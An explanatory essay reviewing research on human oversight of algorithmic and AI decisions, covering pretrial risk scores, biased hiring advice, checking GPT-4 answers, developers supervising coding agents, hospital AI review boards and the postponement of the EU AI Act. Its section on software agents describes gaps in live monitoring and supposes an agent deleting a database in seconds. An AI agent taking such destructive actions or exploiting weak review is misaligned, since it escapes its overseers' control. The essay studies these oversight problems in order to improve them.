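After an arrest in the US, a court decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and many judges see a risk score before deciding. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how such a score changes people's predictions. They trained a model on the records of 47,141 released defendants, 29.8% of whom missed a court date or were arrested again. The model used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race or gender.

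The researchers then recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race and gender, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicted a 30% risk for a defendant who did neither would earn 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

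| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, closing about 59% of the gap in reward between people working without it and the score alone. But most people would have done even better by copying the score, and only 23.7% of those who saw it beat it.

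Participants did not know when to rely on the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do.

The score also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. Green and Chen measured its influence by how far predictions moved towards the score when people saw it, as a share of the gap between the score and predictions made without it. If people predict 30% without the score, the score is 50% and people who see it predict 40%, its influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than predictions made without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both.

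Participants also predicted a higher risk than the model's score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). This difference seems to come from facts such as earlier arrests, which are more common among the Black defendants in the data and which the model had already counted. Counting them again makes the prediction worse. Showing the score still reduced false positives for both groups, by a similar share of the possible improvement.

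### How judges respond to advice

Judges have more training and more at stake than people doing a 20-minute online task. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI in judicial decisions, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations of a common pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the recommendations, overall or by race or gender.

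One likely reason is that the tool was no better than the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the same trial and found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been too harsh, and wrong more often than the judges' unaided decisions. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, the score was better than the people using it, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. Another problem with the trial, raised by Wang and Baiocchi, is that it assigned the tool case by case, so what a judge learned from the recommendations could carry over into cases without them. The trial's researchers tested for this and found no effect, but their test may have been too weak to detect one.

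Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed an algorithm by overriding its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which suggests that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but the finding is consistent with the idea that overrides help when the reviewer has relevant information the system does not.

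Overrides can also widen differences between groups. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the advice of a sentencing tool in Virginia were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may be a cause, though facts missing from the data could also explain part of the association.

American judges seem more inclined to ignore algorithms than to obey them. Kentucky's tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual release rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. That may not hold for bank clerks, who have less authority and whose managers may want them to follow the score.

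### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen candidates had performed.

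One group of professionals decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that they followed each 55% of the time. This is modest reliance, because each choice was between two people and choosing at random would match the advice about half the time. Even so, the professionals' oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model.

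The fair model reduced gender bias in the professionals' decisions but not nationality bias, even though nationality had been removed from the software. Before they saw any advice, German professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and Italian professionals had said they preferred Italian applicants.

The professionals also had a financial reason to accept biased advice. The generic hiring model was right 91% of the time in the researchers' checks, compared with 85% for the fair one. Real employers may have the same incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

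Evidence from Denmark is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the recruiter could look through a list of candidates recommended by AI or skip it and search the CV database. They compared how often the AI and the recruiters selected qualified men and qualified women. Lists that recruiters compiled alone were fairer than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

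The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy was, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the result. Two differences from the Commission's experiment probably helped. The database hid candidates' names, photos and gender, and recruiters could look for other people instead of choosing between two candidates.

### Checking answers from a system that knows more

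Oversight gets harder when the reviewer knows less than the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise, each with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so people checking its answers had to score above 75% to do better than if they had always copied it. Reading both sets of arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. If people catch five more of the model's 25 errors in 100 questions but also reject five more of its 75 correct answers, their overall accuracy stays the same.

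In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or chatbots alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that people mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they did not. This strategy works only while people can correctly answer questions that the model gets wrong, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

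### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, losing accuracy on decisions but gaining on tasks such as writing. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

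A newer review of health care seems to find the opposite. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) collected 140 studies published up to October 2025, and 86% reported favourable results. Of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 were favourable.

The two reviews mostly use different benchmarks. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly, the AI 90%, and doctors using the AI 86%. In the kind of study that Strong and colleagues collected, this would be a success, because the AI helped the doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues would count it as a loss, because the doctors made the AI's results worse. A hospital needs the comparison with doctors alone to decide whether to give its doctors the tool, and the comparison with the AI alone to judge whether they are an effective check on it.

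A favourable result in these studies may also be weak evidence that patients benefit. Some of the 140 studies measured only time saved or whether staff liked the system, and just four of the 26 on treatment decisions measured patients' health or what happened to them during a procedure. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors catch the most dangerous errors, but it would have to measure those errors separately.

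### When explanations help reviewers

Many proposals for better oversight would give the reviewer an explanation of each output. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, describes a second experiment from 2019 that compared this with other ways of presenting a score. In it, 1,156 participants predicted behaviour before trial and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. People alone and the score differed in accuracy, and the table shows how much of that gap each method closed.

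| What participants saw | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 46% | 68% |
| The score, after making their own prediction | 60% | 82% |
| The score, then the true outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

Participants who saw the score with a list of the factors that had raised or lowered it did no better than those who saw the score alone. For loans, people with these explanations relied more on the score when it was more accurate, as one would hope, but in the pretrial cases they did the opposite.

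Asking people to make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best. Compared with showing the score alone, it also reduced the racial difference in how much the score raised people's predictions by about 80%. Part of the benefit came from practice, since these participants' predictions before seeing the score were better than those of people who never saw one. Telling people the outcome of each case was surprisingly harmful. After learning whether a defendant had been rearrested, many started predicting 0% or 100%, which produces a large error when it is wrong.

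The medical evidence is mixed too. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, explanations made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some explanations added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much, so at least seven studies showed both benefits and drawbacks. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

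An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it against other evidence. If the explanation for refusing a loan is the applicant's £3,000 income, but her payslip shows £30,000, the loan officer can spot the mistake. If the explanation is her short credit history, which is accurate and sounds sensible, the officer learns little about whether the refusal was right but may trust it more. Tests of explanations therefore need to include cases the software got wrong.

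### Overseeing software agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used AI agents to write software. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the authors' employer. The developers described four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Listing things the agent must never delete |
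| Planning with the agent | Agreeing on a design and dividing it into small tasks |
| Monitoring it live | Watching its log of actions and stopping it |
| Reviewing the result | Reading the changed code and running tests |

The developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never looked for an agent's reasoning as it worked. When they caught a mistake partway through, they could not reliably correct it. One developer reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

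They relied much more on reviewing the finished code, which was difficult because there was a lot of it and they had not written it. Whenever an agent fixed one problem, they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. Many therefore took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.
- They accepted code that passed its tests without reading all of it.
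- They skimmed summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another became more confident when two agents gave similar answers. Both checks are weak, because a person new to a language may miss subtle errors and two agents can make the same mistake. Tests are better evidence, but if the agent also wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as the code.

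Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex for people to check completely. This view is reasonable for prototypes, where several developers were happy to leave the agent alone, but much less reasonable for software that pays benefits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would make live monitoring more important and the final review harder.

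The interviews do not show how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them, and neither would a log of approvals, because a click looks the same whether or not the person read the request. A company could find out by planting a few clearly wrong requests in a setting where they can do no damage and counting how many its staff approve.

Overseers also need to be able to stop an agent quickly. If a company can halt any of its agents within 30 seconds of an order, its overseers have real power to act. But somebody first has to notice the problem, and an agent with the right permissions could delete a database in under 30 seconds.

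### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

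In *State v. Loomis*, a case that Green and Chen discuss, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required that COMPAS scores come with a notice of their limitations and emphasised that courts should "exercise discretion" when using them. This assumes that judges can tell which scores to discount. In Green and Chen's experiments, the participants, who were not judges, could not reliably do so however the score was presented.

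Oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewer for failures that the system's creators caused. Researchers call such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk with 90 seconds per application may have to answer for a wrongful refusal, even though the bank bought the software and set his workload. Yet he may feel less responsible for his decisions because the computer seems to be in charge.

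The main reply is that bad oversight is a reason to improve oversight. Child welfare staff in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, according to The Parliament Magazine, and some of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. Removing the reviewer would also leave no one to correct a faulty system.

The evidence for different ways to improve human oversight varies. Training can help, as it did when people made their own prediction before seeing the score, but practice with outcomes made them worse, so a bank cannot assume that all training helps. Reducing reviewers' workloads is promising because people defer to automation more when they have a lot to think about, according to a review that Recchia and colleagues cite. A bank can also plant errors to find out which mistakes its reviewers miss. Airports already do this by inserting images of fictional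 weapons into the X-rays that security staff check.

The most demanding proposal is to prove that oversight works before relying on it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some officers always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the tool's immediate effect from the effects of officers getting used to it and losing skill. A trial that assigns the tool case by case, like the one with the judges, cannot separate them.

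Fairness is harder to test than accuracy because people may disagree about which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a deployer's overseer would have to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to show that the software unduly influenced the overseer, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A bank could avoid part of this problem by choosing its fairness criterion before the trial and explaining it to its officers.

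Green would accept much of this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they adopt the system. His critics could support the same tests but let an agency start using the system while it gathers the evidence. Getting the evidence first seems better for a system that refuses people loans or benefits, because otherwise it can wrongly refuse people while the agency is still finding out whether its reviewers can catch mistakes.

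## How organisations apply the criteria and handle conflicts between them

Evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes protects people only if someone in the organisation must request that evidence and can reject the system if it is missing. Many organisations now have a review process for this. A useful example is a hospital that wants software to help decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The software could rank one group's patients too low, most patients would not know about it, and nurses would have only minutes to overrule it.

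### One triage tool, from request to withdrawal

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at a large health system in the southeastern and midwestern US. For example, one of its hospitals might want a tool that scores each emergency patient's risk of getting much worse within hours.

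The clinical leader responsible for the tool fills in an intake form. It covers the problem the tool is meant to solve, its exact use, the expected benefits, the evidence, any regulatory approval and the worst case, which here might be a man dying of a heart attack in the waiting room.

A data scientist then answers ten screening questions, and a single worrying answer triggers an in-depth review. The triage tool would raise concerns on several questions because its errors could do serious harm, it supports treatment decisions, and access to care already differs between groups. About half of the systems reviewed so far have been screened as low-risk, which leaves more time for reviewing tools like this one.

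The in-depth review has up to 16 questions. The table shows how four of them might turn out.

| Question | Answer for the triage tool | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Does substantial evidence show that the benefits outweigh the risks? | Yes, from two similar hospitals | Moderate |
| Does adequate evidence show that it works well for all key groups? | No, the vendor has no results by ethnicity | High |
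| Is the outside evidence strong enough to skip a local test? | No | High |
| Could it trigger harmful actions without human review? | No, a nurse confirms every ranking | Moderate |

One "high" answer makes the whole system high-risk. Wells and colleagues decided against a weighted total because it can dilute a serious problem. A tool with 15 good answers and one terrible one would still score 94%.

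High-risk systems go to a committee with legal, clinical, technical and ethical expertise. The committee can approve a system under the conditions set for high-risk uses, allow only a pilot or research study, or reject it. For the triage tool, a pilot seems the obvious choice, with the software scoring patients but not showing the scores to nurses, who work as before.

The questions refer only to "adequate" evidence, so the hospital still has to choose its thresholds. It might require the tool to flag at least 95% of the patients in each group who turn out to need urgent care. If the pilot includes 40 such patients from one ethnic group and the tool flags 38, the measured rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 83% and 99%. With 380 out of 400, the range would narrow to about 92% to 97%. The hospital should decide before the pilot how much uncertainty it will accept, because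 the department that wants the tool will be tempted afterwards to treat 38 out of 40 as a pass.

An impact assessment covers the people affected as well as the software. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most systems on its high-risk list, which includes emergency triage. A hospital will have to describe how and how often it will use a triage tool, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It will have to notify the regulator of the results but will not need its approval.

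CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has published a bank of more than 200 questions for this kind of work, based on Australia's eight AI ethics principles. It links broad questions to detailed ones. An executive might answer whether the hospital has checked the tool for unfair results, while the developers say which groups they compared and where the data came from. The links make it harder for the executive to answer "yes" when nobody has done the detailed checks.

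After launch, Wells and colleagues require the leader responsible for each system to confirm at regular intervals that

- staff still use it as approved,
- the data and workflow have not changed substantially,
- it is delivering the expected benefits,
- no new risks have appeared, and
- new regulations raise no concerns.

High-risk systems also need a label that summarises the review, and regular training for users. If the review found specific risks, the leader must also report on each one, with measurements if possible. The weakness of the confirmation is that it comes from the person who asked for the tool.

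Those measurements are harder to interpret than the pilot's. If the tool flags a patient and doctors treat her early enough to prevent a crisis, the flag may look like a false alarm in the records. The hospital could ask doctors to review a sample of cases, including patients the tool ranked low.

The hospital also needs a rule for withdrawing the tool. In April 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, and its sepsis warning software began to raise many spurious alerts. The hospital's AI committee took the software out of use, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021. A hospital without such a committee might have left the software running until individual doctors began to ignore its alerts.

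### What the general frameworks leave open

Two frameworks that apply to any industry cover similar steps. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions:

| Function | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Assign responsibility for the tool and write the policies |
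| Map | Describe its use, its limits and the people it affects |
| Measure | Choose measures, test the tool and track the results |
| Manage | Decide which risks to deal with first, and be able to switch the tool off |

The framework tells organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate but does not prescribe an amount. Wells and colleagues found that it gave health systems little practical guidance.

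ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. To comply, the organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out.

The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular system is fair or accurate. One certified hospital could require its triage tool to catch 99% of urgent patients and another could accept 85%, as long as each had followed its own procedures. This makes sense for a standard that covers every industry, but patients should not treat the certificate as a safety test.

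### Harmonised standards and the delayed high-risk rules

European standards were meant to be more specific. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but doesn't define what is suitable for a triage tool, for example. According to the European Parliament's research service, the law presumes that a system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its approach is good enough.

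The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one of August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286:2026 covers quality management, so a vendor that follows it gets no presumption that its training data are free of bias or that nurses can oversee its tool. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to its code of practice, which does not create a presumption of compliance.

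Private bodies are therefore deciding much of the detail of what the law requires. In late November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that they do this more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The missing standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Union's amending regulation also cites the late appointment of national authorities, and argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. With the original date, a vendor might have redesigned its triage tool in 2026 only to find that a standard published in 2027 required something different. National authorities might also have interpreted the same article differently.

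Critics of the delay disagree with one another. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone this problem without fixing it. Civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

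The delay also lets more systems qualify for the exemption for unchanged systems already in use before the deadline. Under the European Union's regulation, this exemption covers every copy of a model, including those sold after the deadline. If a vendor supplies its triage tool to one private clinic in November 2027, it can sell the same version to other private clinics for years without meeting the high-risk rules.

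Some postponement was hard to avoid because the standards were so late, but the exemption for older systems did not need to be so generous. A fixed end date for all of them would have given vendors time without rewarding them for leaving a design unchanged.

### Testing for bias without asking for consent

Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet, even when an organisation has every standard in place. The hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity to check whether its tool misses urgent patients more often in one ethnic group. But the GDPR treats ethnicity as sensitive data, and patients may have good reasons not to share it.

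The hospital could test the tool only on patients who agree, but they may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 200 patients in one group need urgent care.

| | Urgent patients | Flagged by the tool | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the test | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Refused | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Everyone | 200 | 178 | 89% |

The hospital would see only the first row and approve a tool that falls well short of its 95% threshold. This could easily happen if people who distrust hospitals refuse more often and have less in their medical records for the software to use.

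The 2026 amendment offers a way round this. It treats finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data without explicit consent. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, where the bias could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Using the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to

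- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work,
- limit reuse and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes,
- control and document who has access,
- keep the data from other parties,
- delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and
- record why it needed them.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a narrow scope and robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reported in January.

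These conditions protect patients but make testing harder. The hospital has the ethnicity data and the vendor has the model, but the hospital may not simply send the data over. It could run the test itself and give the vendor only the totals, but it would need staff who can do this, and an outside auditor could not easily check the result. The deletion rule means the hospital would have to collect the data again if bias returned or changed direction after launch, as it did with Amsterdam's Smart Check. Article 4a also doesn't help if the hospital never recorded ethnicity, since patients can still decline to give it.

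The patients who would have refused lose the most, because the hospital uses their data anyway. This seems acceptable for a test that could prevent deaths in their own group, provided the hospital tells them about it and uses the data for nothing else.

### Fixed fairness thresholds and human discretion

A fairness threshold is meant to stop staff from explaining away a bad result, but human oversight depends on staff being free to depart from the system's output. Suppose a hospital has 100 urgent patients in each of two groups and allows a gap of at most three percentage points between the groups in the share who get top priority.

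| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90 | 90 | 0 points |
| After nurses' review | 96 | 92 | 4 points |

The nurses have helped both groups but broken the rule. The quickest way to comply would be to move an urgent patient in group A down the queue, which would be hard to defend. Telling nurses to stop overruling the tool would be worse, because ten urgent patients in each group would then wait.

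Dropping the threshold is not a good answer either. The nurses may have caught more errors in group A because they speak the same language as its patients, and the hospital would want to know if so. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, so human judgement does not guarantee fairness.

The hospital can require the tool to meet the threshold before launch. After launch, nurses can overrule the tool for any patient if they give a brief reason, and the hospital compares the final decisions by group every month. A gap above three points leads to an investigation but doesn't reverse any nurse's decision.

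Under this compromise, patients in group B may be treated less well for a month or more before anyone acts. With small groups, it could take much longer to tell a real gap from chance. The form for giving reasons should take seconds to fill in, and nurses should also complete it when they accept doubtful scores, so that overruling the tool is not the only choice that takes extra work. The investigation also needs a deadline, or managers could discuss the threshold every month without ever enforcing it.

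### Disclosure, privacy and gaming

Patients and researchers would learn most about the tool from detailed results for every group. But if the hospital reports that the tool missed one of the three pregnant teenagers it assessed in March, people in a small town may know who she was. Organisations usually leave out small groups, as New York's hiring auditors are allowed to do, or combine several years of results. Leaving groups out hides the results for those on which the tool has been tested least, and combining years delays finding problems. The hospital could give the full figures to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality, but patients would then have to trust the regulator to check them.

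Publishing how a triage tool calculates its scores can help patients manipulate them. If a patient with a sprained wrist learns that reporting chest pain moves people up the queue, he may claim to have it, and someone sicker will wait longer. Organisations therefore often publish a system's purpose and general results but share the exact weights only with regulators and approved researchers.

Keeping the weights secret prevents outsiders from finding errors in them, and a vendor can use the fear of gaming as an excuse to hide a poor product. Organisations can limit this problem by asking which inputs people could change without changing what the system is meant to measure. A patient can exaggerate pain but can't easily fake a blood oxygen reading taken by a nurse. The risk of gaming might therefore justify secrecy about the weight of reported pain, but not about the weight of blood oxygen.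 In lending, some behaviour that looks like gaming is what the bank wants, because an applicant who pays off a debt after the bank discloses that debt affects its decision becomes a better borrower.

The general frameworks could not have resolved any of the three conflicts in advance, but they can require the hospital to record which compromise it chose and why, so that someone can later challenge the choice.

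### What 161 studies found inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how far companies follow such processes. The team began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computing and other databases, and followed citations until no new papers turned up. They kept 161 peer-reviewed studies up to August 2025 that used interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods with people working on AI in industry. Two researchers coded the papers, and the whole team helped group the findings into themes. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review.

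Organisations' practices have improved since 2019. In early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and testing often depended on one keen colleague or followed a public scandal. Studies published since 2023 describe specialised jobs, regular tests, internal audits and review boards. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics was being taken more seriously.

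The obstacles have changed much less. More than 120 of the papers found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary knowledge or training, and more than 120 found that companies gave it lower priority than developing products. More than 100 found the available guidance too abstract. In one study, practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them and then picked some to justify the model. Start-ups had the most trouble finding time and money.

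Responsibility is also spread across companies. A firm that wants to test its system for bias may find that a customer holds the sensitive data it needs, as the triage vendor would. Practitioners called for involving outside experts and users earlier, but companies mostly consulted users after finishing the main features.

These findings are good evidence of what practitioners experience, but weaker evidence of what works. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. A manager may believe that a checklist has made her products fairer, but to test this, a company would have to give the checklist to some randomly chosen teams and not to others, and compare the faults in what they built.

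The comparison over time has a similar weakness, because later studies mostly interviewed different people from earlier ones, and companies with achievements to report may be more willing to take part. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and most studies either predate the widespread use of generative AI or do not focus on it.

Practitioners often used the prospect of regulation to persuade managers to fund responsible AI work. The postponement of the AI Act gives companies more time to prepare, but it also makes that argument less urgent.

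### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that improve a company's reputation or help it avoid regulation without changing what it does. Some practitioners in the studies agreed, describing documentation as a compliance task and fairness tests as a performance. They feared that reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises. Deng and colleagues also cite research on companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business.

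This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to discrimination law, which was vague about what they had to do. Employers set up personnel offices and grievance procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment even where little had changed. A law that requires an AI review board could have the same result if regulators check only that the board exists.

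But review processes have also stopped or changed systems. The University of Michigan's committee withdrew the sepsis software, and Amsterdam shelved Smart Check after a pilot. In 2021 Reuters reported that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, after an internal review concluded that the system could perpetuate bias. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire software designed to infer people's emotions from their faces, after a review under its responsible AI standard. These decisions cost the companies some business, so such processes are not always for show.

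These are only examples, and companies have good reason to publicise their refusals and keep quiet about reviews that a sales team overruled. A company that makes a good decision may later drop the process that led to it. In 2023 Microsoft laid off a team that helped product designers apply its AI principles, although it kept its central responsible AI office.

A better test would be for each organisation to publish how many systems it reviewed, changed, refused and withdrew, with reasons. Wells and colleagues report how many systems passed as low-risk, and that many others lacked enough evidence and needed more research or a pilot first, but they don't report how many were refused. A committee that refused nothing may still have an effect, because staff may drop weak proposals before they reach it. But if it had also changed nothing in 100 reviews, the hospital would have little reason to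 keep it. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators require organisations to show what they did about the risks they found.
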